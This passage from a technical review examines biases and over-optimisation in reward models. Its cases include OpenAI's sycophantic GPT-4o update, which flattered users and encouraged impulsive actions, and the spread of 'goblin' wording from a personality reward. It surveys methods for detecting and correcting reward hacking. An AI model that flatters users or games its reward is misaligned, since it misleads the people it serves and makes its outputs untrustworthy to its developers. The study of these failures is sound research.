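The researchers also trained policies on the four public reward models, with and without rounding. Rounding gave clearly better results in 10 of 24 comparisons, and they report no significant losses in the other 14. But in one of those 14, average accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one of the three runs with rounding collapsed. The fall wasn't significant because results varied so much between runs. Rounding looks promising, but all the policies came from one 8-billion-parameter model, and three runs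 per setting are too few to rule out occasional failures.

### Thumbs-up and GPT-4o

Two accounts from OpenAI describe similar failures in deployed products. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage before withdrawing the update.

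OpenAI had tested the update before release. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable results from users and released the update.

The user trial was a poor check on this reward because the two shared a bias. Such trials at OpenAI measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers and patterns of use. If people click thumbs-up on agreeable answers, a policy trained on those clicks will do well in a trial that counts them. Held-out labels share the biases of training labels in the same way. The testers noticed something because they judged the answers in a different way.

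It is uncertain how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks. The update also included new uses of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no results for a version without the clicks. It also doesn't say whether it trained a reward model on the clicks or used them another way.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less harmful habit whose cause is better documented. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The numbers rose again with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses at the time but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

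The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which explains some of the difference. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the two words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers containing them in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The company doesn't say how much higher, so we know the tendency was widespread but not how strong it was. Even a small advantage could have been enough, because optimisation amplifies slight preferences.

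The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions, but during training creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without those instructions. The company then found many examples of these words in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, probably because that data included answers from earlier models. A policy trained on such examples uses the words more, and its answers can end up in the next round of data. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become more common in the same way, but most uses of "frog" were relevant.

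OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI resorted to instructing Codex, its coding tool, never to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant (quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, 2026).

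OpenAI doesn't state how it built the Nerdy reward. It could have been a reward model trained on human labels, or a language model grading answers against a description of the style. Training rewarded creature words as a proxy for playfulness, but this isn't necessarily a case of annotator bias, because annotators may never have preferred an answer for mentioning a goblin.

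## How far can a reward model be corrected?

OpenAI dealt with the goblins by removing the reward that favoured them. A developer who still needs the reward has to correct it. They can do this in the labels, during training, in the finished reward model, or by combining several reward models. Most of these corrections reduce the bias they target, but the resulting policy may not be better, because correcting one bias can strengthen another.

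### A bias term for each annotator

Filtering out inconsistent annotators does nothing about a bias that consistent annotators share. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, keep all the labels and instead give each annotator a bias term. Let t(A) be 1 if answer A has a chosen trait, such as being much longer than its rival, and 0 if it doesn't. Annotator k then prefers A to B with probability

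σ( r(A) − r(B) + bₖ · (t(A) − t(B)) ),

where bₖ measures how much that annotator favours the trait. If both answers have the trait, or neither does, the extra term disappears and the ordinary Bradley-Terry model remains. If only the winner has it and bₖ is positive, the bias explains part of the win, so the label moves the rewards less. A win against the bias moves them more.

Ferrara and colleagues prove that, even with bias terms, labels can't separate a bias that annotators share from quality. A developer can learn from the labels how much more one annotator favours a trait than another does, but adding any amount to the reward for the trait and subtracting the same amount from every annotator's bias leaves all predicted choices unchanged. The developer therefore has to decide how common the trait should be. By default, the method keeps it roughly as common as it was in the starting policy,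 but the developer can set a different target.

In one test of the method on DPO, every answer ended with a signature whose first name signalled a gender and a race, and 60 simulated annotators on average favoured some kinds of name. The starting policies used each kind about half the time. After ordinary DPO, they used the favoured kinds 96–99% of the time, compared with 49–61% after DPO with bias terms.

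With labels from 227 real annotators, ordinary DPO lengthened answers by 96 tokens in a policy with 0.5 billion parameters and by 68 tokens in one with 8 billion. Bias terms removed about half of the increase. Removing all of it might have been wrong, since some longer answers are better. Ferrara and colleagues therefore compared how accurately each policy's implicit reward predicted new labels when the answers differed in length and when they didn't. After ordinary DPO, accuracy was 9 to 13 percentage points higher when lengths differed, which suggests reliance on length. With bias terms, the difference was at most 5 points. An older length correction removed 77–89% of the added tokens, but accuracy was then lower when lengths differed, a sign of overcorrection.

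One bias term for all annotators worked about as well as a separate term for each, because the policy is not given the annotator's identity. Developers who didn't record who gave each label can therefore still use the method. They could also add the same term to the loss of a separate reward model, but the researchers did not test this.

### Changing how the reward model trains

An earlier approach separated length from quality inside the reward model. In *ODIN* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues gave the model two outputs whose sum had to predict the labels. They trained one output to track length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, then discarded the length output and trained the policy on the remaining one. This method addresses one bias that the developer has already identified, and it can also discard real quality that correlates with length.

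The method of Yang and colleagues, who trained a reward model to keep its ability to write text, needs no named bias. They keep the layer that predicts the next token, place the reward output beside it, and train both on the same hidden states:

loss = (1 − α) · Bradley-Terry loss + α · text loss.

In the simplest version, which was also the most reliable, the text loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the preferred answers. The hidden states therefore have to stay useful for generating text, which should limit the feature distortion described earlier. The table gives accuracy in percent for a 2-billion-parameter model. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench are the two tests with unfamiliar prompts and answers.

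| Training pairs | Method | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | With text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | With text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

On both unfamiliar tests, the model with the text loss and 40,000 pairs beat the ordinary one with ten times as many.

The text loss also reduced over-optimisation. Yang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter proxies on a gold model's labels and used them to pick the best of up to 405 answers. The gold reward rose by about 1.5 with the text loss and 0.5 without it. In reinforcement learning, the gold reward soon began to fall with ordinary proxies but kept rising with those trained with the text loss. Reversing a quarter of the labels made the ordinary proxies much worse but did little harm to the others. But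 like other experiments with a gold model, these can't show whether the text loss helps against annotator bias.

### Editing a finished reward model

Adding training pairs that contradict a bias, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, means training the reward model again. Fein and colleagues remove the bias from the finished model with a small edit. They collect hidden states for answers with a trait and for matching answers without it, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction p that represents the trait. Before the output layer computes the reward, they replace the hidden state h with

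h′ = h − (p · h) p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p. They tested this on five public reward models. The table shows the results for one of them, with 8 billion parameters, from the Allen Institute for AI. The last two rows come from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Padded correct answer chosen over a wrong one, mathematics | 56.2% | 75.5% |
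| Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Variation in accuracy with the position of the correct option, mathematics (standard deviation) | 10.8 points | 7.9 points |
| Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion | 50.0% | 36.2% |
| Agreement with a user's right suggestion | 82.6% | 37.2% |

The edit corrected length bias more cleanly than the other biases. The four newer reward models undervalued padded answers, and the edit reduced this bias in all of them, though in one the change was too small to rule out chance. The edit also reduced the opposite bias in an older model, which favored padded answers. That model's rate of choosing correct answers when they were padded fell from 84% to 47%, about the same as its rate for unpadded ones, so its earlier success had come from length rather than mathematics.

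**The edit also reduced the bias against hedging, but it weakened a useful preference for direct answers.** Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered accuracy by 23 points on average across the five models, and the edit removed almost all of this loss. But on mathematics questions they could answer, the newer models went from almost always preferring a direct correct answer to a hedged one to doing so only 60–74% of the time. The original preference was sound, because a direct answer is better when it is correct.

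A related edit dealt with answers that state their confidence as low, medium or high. At full strength, the edit raised the correlation between the confidence a reward model favoured and its accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The second model did better at half strength, so developers have to tune the edit for each model.

**Answer-order bias yielded only partly.** On multiple-choice questions, the edit clearly reduced it in some models and made almost no difference in others.

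The edit did not fix the reward model's sycophancy. The model agreed less with users who were wrong, but its agreement with users who were right fell by much more (last two rows of the table). On mathematics, the edit actually raised agreement with wrong suggestions, from 75.6% to 88.7%. The direction that represents agreement seems to overlap with information the model needs to judge whether agreement is right.

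The fifth bias concerns style. Rewards correlated with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Fein and colleagues argue that no single linear edit can remove this bias, because style is too closely tied to content.

Applying the edits together lowered the five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. In best-of-n sampling, the length edit improved the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval for four of the five.

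In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) edit individual neurons in a reward model. They look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold type. They fix these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values. The reward model should then compare two answers as if both had a typical amount of each feature.

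The gains were small. Accuracy on RewardBench rose by less than 0.2 points in both reward models tested. Policies trained on labels from the edited models had length-corrected win rates 0.4 to 4.4 points higher, but it isn't clear that reduced bias was the cause. One of the reward models, FsfairX, still preferred the longer answer about 63% of the time after the edit, and relied on the other four features about as much as before. Subtracting a fixed amount of reward per character produced higher length-corrected win rates in all four comparisons, although it lowered uncorrected win rates.

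In both methods, the researchers choose the biases in advance. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, start with a list of traits, including length, confidence and sycophancy, and let the method choose which to correct for each new dataset. For each trait, they find the direction C in which the hidden states vary with it, then change the output layer's weights W to

W′ = W − λ · (W · C / |C|²) · C.

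The method sets λ to change the rewards as much as possible without lowering accuracy on held-out labels by more than a fixed amount. For each new dataset, it picks the traits that most affect the rewards, a step that requires answers but no labels.

Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. Two of the five had been trained with the text loss of Yang and colleagues and started at 49% and 51%, so the text loss had not removed their preference for style. On Chatbot Arena votes chosen because style conflicts with the preferred answer, average accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, a large gain but still no better than guessing. Tests made up of misleading pairs favour any shift against style, even one that would lower accuracy on ordinary pairs.

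The policy results are more informative. Reinforcement learning with one original reward model raised the average length of a Qwen policy's answers from 274 to 331 words. With the edited reward model, the average was 285, and Claude Sonnet 5, as judge, rated the answers' quality slightly higher (4.5 against 4.3 out of 10). A Llama policy's answers also got shorter, with no change in quality. Both policies became less sycophantic, which seems to conflict with the results of Fein and colleagues. But the judge rated how sycophantic the answers were, not whether the policies still agreed with users who were right.

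### Combining several reward models

Another way to reduce errors is to train several reward models and use their average or lowest reward. Errors that only one model makes then matter less, because an answer has to score well with the others too. Yang and colleagues compared their method with an ensemble of three ordinary reward models. With 400,000 training pairs, the ensemble raised accuracy from 73.4% to 76.8% on HHH-Alignment and from 71.2% to 73.7% on MT-Bench.

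Ensembles can't remove errors that their members share. In the earlier example of picking the best of 1,000 answers, the reward model overrated the chosen answer by about 2.3 points. If half the error variance is common to all members, even an unlimited number of them would only reduce that overrating to about 1.3 points.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) found this limit in practice. Ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately reduced it more than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Neither type eliminated it, because all the members of an ensemble made similar mistakes. This fits the earlier evidence that reward models inherit some biases from their base models and learn others from shared labels.

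### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias can push a policy towards another bias, which they call reward bias substitution. This can happen when a reward model favours several correlated traits. Three of these researchers also worked on the linear edits of Fein and colleagues.

Suppose a reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of length and one for each standard deviation of confidence. In the starting policy's answers, the two traits have a correlation of −0.5, because hedging takes extra words. If both traits are normally distributed, training with optimisation strength β raises average confidence by

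β · (1 − 0.5) = 0.5β standard deviations.

The reward for length partly cancels the reward for confidence, since longer answers tend to hedge more. If a developer removes the reward for length, average confidence rises by β, twice as much as with both rewards, although the reward for confidence hasn't changed.

To test this, Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with a strong public reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. They repeated each setting four times.

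| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have thought the correction had worked. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

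This result is weaker evidence that the damage came from a shift towards confidence. Accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by only 4, so shorter answers may have hurt accuracy in some other way. The penalty was also fixed rather than based on an estimate of the reward model's length bias. Fein and colleagues had found that this reward model undervalued padded answers to mathematics problems, so the penalty may have added to an existing bias against length.

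Two other studies found similar side effects. When Ferrara and colleagues used the older length correction at its published strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens, but the policy used more Markdown formatting than it did after ordinary DPO. Shinoda and colleagues found that a length penalty raised the average number of exclamation marks per answer from 0.50 to 0.66 with one reward model but did not raise it with the other.

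Substitution is hard to detect because researchers usually test a correction on a fixed set of answers, while the policy later generates different ones. Lamparth and colleagues showed this by testing a published method that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the result. On AlpacaEval, the method reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to all prompts were pooled. But best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. Three of them had a stronger length preference than before.

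They also prove that no score based only on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the true reward of every answer is known. Their proof uses the same reward model, correction and test answers with four starting policies. The test scores are identical, but training has a different outcome for each policy. The proof doesn't show how often substitution happens.

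The remedy is to test the trained policy, or the answers that best-of-n selects, and to measure other traits as well as the corrected one. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting policies and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to rule out substitution. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting. One of the five was Fein and colleagues' work on linear edits, though those edits still improved results for four of five reward models in a retest.

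The risk is greatest for corrections to a single trait, such as a length penalty, ODIN's separate output, a single linear edit or the penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues propose. Bias terms can cover several traits, but when Ferrara and colleagues declared only one of the two biases they had planted, the other stayed in the policy. BiasReducer comes closer to passing the proposed test, since its researchers corrected several traits and measured verbosity, sycophancy and quality in trained policies, but their main policy results don't include confidence. The text loss and ensembles don't target a trait, so they carry less risk of this failure, but they leave shared biases in place.

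### What a correction needs in advance

The targeted methods all require someone to name the bias first and a way to detect it, usually a measurement such as word count or pairs of answers with and without the trait. Someone must also decide how much of the trait's influence is bias, and Ferrara and colleagues proved that this can't be determined from the labels alone.

Finding biases automatically would help with the first requirement. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to propose reasons why a reward model scored one answer above another. They test each reason by adding the behaviour it names to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise that answer's reward, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower that answer's reward. Even after the language model was trained on the results of such tests, fewer than half of its proposed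 reasons passed both.

The method used 50 pairs of answers to identify six possible biases in one reward model. Some were familiar, such as padding and assertive wording. Others would be easy to leave off a list of biases, such as repeating the user's details back to them or adding precise-looking estimates of uncertainty.

He and colleagues then fine-tuned three reward models on pairs in which the worse answer displayed these behaviours. Accuracy on a test of reward hacking rose by 1.0 to 8.5 points. Fine-tuning on the same amount of ordinary preference data produced much of this improvement, and the targeted pairs added only a further 0.4 to 3.1 points. The researchers also relied on a language model to decide which behaviours were unrelated to quality, so they could have missed biases that this model shares.

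## Do AI labels, written criteria or reasoning judges avoid these failures?

The corrections described so far all still use a classifier fitted to human choices. Developers can instead get the labels from a language model, use a judge that writes its reasons before giving a verdict, or build the reward from separate written questions. Some, such as DeepSeek, combine these methods.

### Labels from a language model

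Anthropic introduced the best-known version in 2022 as Constitutional AI. Its researchers wrote a list of principles, had a language model choose which of two answers fit them better, and trained a reward model on those choices. They used AI labels for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness. Anyone can read the principles, but the language model still has to interpret them, so its biases can replace the annotators'.

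A labeller biased towards long and heavily formatted answers scores lower on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, than on its easy pairs, where the correct answer does. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) report scores for two labellers, GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B, in *RM-Distiller*. They also had each model label pairs of answers to 10,000 prompts, then trained a 3-billion-parameter classifier on the labels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

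| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o itself | 83.8 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-14B itself | 83.6 | 52.1 |
| Ordinary classifier, GPT-4o labels | 91.9 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary classifier, Qwen3-14B labels | 89.8 | 19.8 |
| RM-Distiller, GPT-4o labels | 86.4 | 32.2 |
| RM-Distiller, Qwen3-14B labels | 87.2 | 34.6 |

Both labellers lost more than 30 points when style favoured the wrong answer. They are old models, so current ones may do better. The ordinary classifiers were far more biased than their labellers and chose the more elaborate answer on most hard pairs. The labels alone probably don't explain this. The answers came from four language models of varying quality, and if the better models also wrote longer answers, the classifiers could easily have learned to rely on length. An ordinary classifier trained instead on existing Skywork pairs, keeping only those where GPT-4o agreed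 with the original label, got 43.2% of the hard pairs right. The pairs and the labels both changed, so this doesn't show which mattered more.

The ordinary classifiers also did poorly on EvalBiasBench, a set of pairs in which common biases favour the wrong answer. They scored 30.0% with GPT-4o's labels and 47.5% with Qwen's, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

RM-Distiller tries to get more from the labeller than a choice. The labeller rewrites each rejected answer, changing as little as possible while fixing what was wrong with it. In one example, it corrects L[0] to L[-1] in an answer about finding the last item of a Python list. The two versions differ mainly in quality, so length and layout say little about which is better. The labeller then scores both, and the classifier learns from

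loss = (reward gap − difference between the labeller's scores)².

Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss is lowest at a finite gap. The researchers also train the classifier to keep its ability to write text, as Yang and colleagues did.

These changes raised the EvalBiasBench scores to 57.5% and 63.8%. They helped most when data were scarce. With GPT-4o labelling answers to only 1,000 prompts, the ordinary classifier scored 50.3% on RewardBench, about the same as guessing, while RM-Distiller scored 76.1%. The method therefore reduces overfitting but doesn't remove the bias towards style. Its accuracy on hard pairs stayed below guessing and below the labellers' accuracy, and with the Skywork pairs it did no better than the ordinary classifier (42.0% against 43.2%).

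A labeller may also favour whichever answer it reads first. Asking for a verdict in both orders largely solves this but doubles the labelling work. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) do this and discard pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. They also tried to train consistency directly by doubling the reward for a correct verdict when the judge was right in both orders. But the doubling applied to every correct judgement in a group, and their training method rescales rewards within each group, which cancelled it.

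A labeller's preference for its own style is harder to remove, because changing the order of the answers doesn't affect it. For this reason, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) left out answers from their judge's own model family in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They also found that a Llama model fine-tuned on human votes gave higher scores to Llama's answers to mathematics questions, so they dropped those answers too. This fits the family preference in RewardBench 2, but neither result shows how large the bias is in the models developers now use as labellers.

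### Judges that write out their reasons

Developers usually train generative reward models with reinforcement learning. They sample several judgements for each pair of answers, reward those whose verdict matches the label, and update the model to make judgements with above-average rewards more likely.

Such a judge should transfer better than a classifier. It needs no new output layer, which removes one cause of feature distortion, and it can use what it learned in pretraining, for instance by working through a calculation before it decides. Its reasons can also apply to unfamiliar prompts, since ignoring a word limit is a fault in any subject. The earlier comparison on physics questions supports the expectation of better transfer. These advantages don't remove annotator bias, because a judge trained on labels that favour long answers gets more reward for favouring them too.

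A judge rewarded only for its verdict can also easily be right for bad reasons, because there are just two possible verdicts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques with critiques that people had written for the same pairs. When the verdict was right, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model. In mathematics, where a lucky guess is much less likely, correct answers rarely came with invalid reasoning.

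These rates are approximate because Gemini judged whether the critiques matched. On 49 critiques that the researchers had checked by hand, it was right 80% to 94% of the time, depending on how they measured the match. Asking it directly whether a critique was sound was less accurate (73%).

Wang and colleagues then gave judges an extra reward when a correct verdict came with a critique that resembled the human one. Both models they trained this way were more accurate on held-out pairs than when only the verdict was rewarded. Few datasets contain human critiques, so they also trained a second model to predict the extra reward for examples without them. The method reduces guessing, but it depends more on annotators, who may overlook factual errors when they write critiques, as they do when they choose between responses.

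Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, take the reasons from a large language model instead. Their judge lists the differences between two answers, marks each as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into criteria, applies the criteria and gives a verdict. Length and decorative formatting count as immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. To create training examples, the large model had to write its criteria from the list of differences without seeing the answers, which made it harder to invent criteria that justified a first impression. The final stage uses

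reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × (how fully the judge's differences and criteria match the reference list).

Each point the judge makes can match only one item on the list, and only the judge's first few points count. Without that limit, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right verdict without matching evidence |
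|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| Then rewarding the verdict alone | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
| Then rewarding verdict and evidence | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

Rewarding the verdict alone made the judge better on RewardBench but worse on RM-Bench, where style is often misleading. The judge seems to have learned shortcuts and written reasons to fit them, so requiring reasons doesn't prevent overfitting. The last column partly reflects the training target, because RIGHTDIFF rewards agreement with the same kind of evidence, so the RM-Bench result is a more independent test.

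RIGHTDIFF reduces the influence of length because its developers decided in advance that length shouldn't count. That decision also excludes any real preference for longer answers if it isn't stated in the prompt. The practical gain over a good classifier was small. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained on RIGHTDIFF's choices had a length-corrected win rate of 42.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 41.5% when trained on a Skywork reward model's choices and 36.2% before training.

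### Quality as optimisation continues

Raychev and colleagues tested how longer training against a generative reward model affects a policy. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on Reddit votes for short stories, and it matched 79% of held-out votes. They used it to label about 22,000 pairs of human-written stories and trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. Some judges wrote out their reasoning and others gave only a verdict. Policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters then wrote new stories and trained on the judges' choices between them. The researchers used the gold model to give each policy an Elo rating at each stage of training.

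At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model on human-written stories more often than the verdict-only judges did. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating. The average advantage was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of the time. Ratings then fell from peak to end by an average of 130 points with reasoning judges and 60 with verdict-only judges.

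Training a judge for longer could also make it less useful. One reasoning judge trained a better policy when its own training was stopped early, at 79.2% accuracy, than when it continued to 82.3%. In another run, a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge climbed to 803 points and then dropped to 501. When the same model served as the judge without any judge training, the policy finished at 542. The fine-tuned judges may have been fitting features of human-written stories that didn't help them judge the policy's stories.

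Larger policies peaked sooner under a reasoning judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion one at about step 320, while smaller ones were still near their best at the end of training. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one. The results may be compatible, because a larger policy could reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps. Larger judges generally helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy.

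This is good evidence that generative reward models can also be over-optimised, and that accuracy on a fixed set of answers poorly predicts how well a judge will train a policy. It is weaker evidence that reasoning does harm. The reasoning judges were trained with reinforcement learning and the others by imitation, so the training method could explain the difference. The gold model also gives only verdicts and belongs to the same Qwen3 family, so it may share biases with the verdict-only judges.

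There are signs that it does. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only judge's policy at its peak began with the same line, which is unlikely in good creative writing. No people compared stories from the two kinds of policy, but a different and much larger model did, and it chose those from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, about what chance would produce.

### A score built from written questions

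Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, replace the single learned score with a list of questions. They had a language model turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 items, each describing one behaviour, such as overstating certainty or giving needlessly harsh feedback. They used 89 of these in their experiments, mostly items on which the answers varied. A language model scores an answer on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum,

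r(x, y) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉,

where s is the score on an item and w is its weight.

The weights are fitted to AI labels. The labeller reads the whole constitution and ranks several answers by repeatedly picking the best one left. The researchers then choose the weights that make these rankings most likely, assuming that the chance of picking an answer is proportional to e^r. With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The fit uses only about 800 rankings, but a model with 89 weights is much less able to memorise them than one with billions of parameters.

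Some behaviours, such as sycophancy, can't be judged from an answer alone, because the work may deserve the praise. Preference labels alone can't separate deserved praise from flattery. To score sycophancy, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a fresh answer and checks whether the verdict changes.

The researchers fitted separate weights for three models, each acting as its own labeller and grader. The weight on sycophancy was negative for GPT-OSS, near zero for Qwen and positive for Gemma, even though the constitution discourages it. Written principles evidently don't stop a labeller from rewarding what they discourage. A single weight can be misleading because related items can offset one another, but a developer can see it and change it, whereas in an ordinary reward model the same tendency would be spread over many parameters.

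Gaebler and colleagues then subtracted a penalty from each answer's score for sycophancy, and an equal one for bending away from the user's view to appear independent. For each prompt, they picked the highest-scoring of several prepared answers and trained the model to imitate it. To test the model, they had users say that they liked or disliked a text and compared its ratings of that text. The penalty substantially reduced the difference in ratings in all three models. It also reduced the difference for arguments, although the training texts were only poems and mathematical solutions. Some difference remained even at the strongest penalty, partly because the grader sometimes gave the more sycophantic answer a lower sycophancy score.

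Written criteria can also block a bias that nobody has noticed, if none of the criteria can express it. The researchers took labels for job recommendations and changed a growing share of them to favour gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models became much more stereotyped in recommending jobs, and also in recommending films, while policies trained with the written criteria barely changed. One criterion penalises treating men and women differently, but none records which of them benefits, so no weighting of the criteria could directly reward the stereotype. The comparison somewhat favours the written criteria, because their weights were also fitted to unaltered labels from three other tasks, whereas the ordinary reward models were fine-tuned only on the altered labels.

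These experiments involve little optimisation, because the policy only imitates the best of a few existing answers. In full reinforcement learning, a policy could find answers that the grader misjudges. It could also drift towards a behaviour that no item covers, which would be another case of reward bias substitution. The researchers leave both risks to future work.

### What written criteria miss

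People can often recognise good work without being able to say what makes it good, so even a long list of criteria may miss preferences that their choices reveal. Spangher and colleagues tried to measure the preferences that criteria miss, using 317 million real-world judgements of 2.8 million texts. The judgements were votes, acceptances, citations and awards, not labels from hired annotators.

For each task, they compared a model given only scores on written criteria and automatic checks with a full model that also read the text. They measured each by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a preferred text above one that wasn't preferred, which is 0.5 for guessing. The missing share is

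(AUC of full model − AUC of criteria) / (AUC of full model − 0.5).

For votes on Reddit stories, the AUC was 0.792 for the full model and 0.665 for the criteria. The 0.127 difference is about 43% of the full model's 0.292 improvement over chance (0.5). The table gives averages for the fields in one of the paper's analyses.

| Field | Share of predictable preference that written criteria miss |
|---|---|
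| Peer review | 39% |
| Creative writing | 39% |
| Humour | 15% |
| Code | 14% |
| Public comments on US regulations | 14% |
| Mathematics | 12% |
| Press releases | 11% |

The gap affects which texts a model selects. When the two models picked different papers as likely to be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the other. For stories, the ratio was 1.5. Two people read texts that only the full model rated highly, and they often mentioned clear writing, a twist or a new idea. These qualities are easy to name but hard to turn into instructions. Gaps tended to be larger where more people took part in a judgement.

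The shares in the table are probably too high, because they depend on which criteria the researchers had found. Adding criteria from other published methods, plus an allowance for undiscovered ones, reduced the average gap over 13 tasks from 38% to 21%. The gap fell from 43% to 27% for story votes and disappeared for the most-read BBC articles. But it remained in most tasks, and Movva and colleagues' short list of features also predicted ordinary preference labels less well than a reward model did.

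This is a reason to keep human labels, especially for writing and research, but it doesn't show that everything the criteria miss is good taste. Spangher and colleagues removed the influence of features they considered irrelevant, such as the time of a post, but an unstated preference could still be a shared bias that nobody has identified. The full model is a language model fitted to human choices, so it can overfit and learn annotators' biases like any other reward model.

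None of the replacements removes both failures, though several reduce one of them.

| Option | Annotator bias | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier on AI labels | Replaces human biases with the labeller's | Remains, and can make the labeller's bias much stronger |
| RM-Distiller's rewritten pairs and scores | The labeller's biases remain | Reduced, most clearly with little data |
| Generative reward model rewarded for verdicts | Learns the biases in its labels | May transfer better, but still learns shortcuts and can be over-optimised |
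| Generative reward model also rewarded for reasons | Reduces biases that the reference reasons exclude, but can add those of their writer | Reduced on benchmarks, with long policy training untested |
| Written criteria with fitted weights | Makes named biases visible and adjustable, and blocks some others | Little room to memorise labels, but a policy could exploit grading errors and missing items |
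| Human labels with an ordinary classifier | Remains, along with preferences that people can't put into words | Remains |
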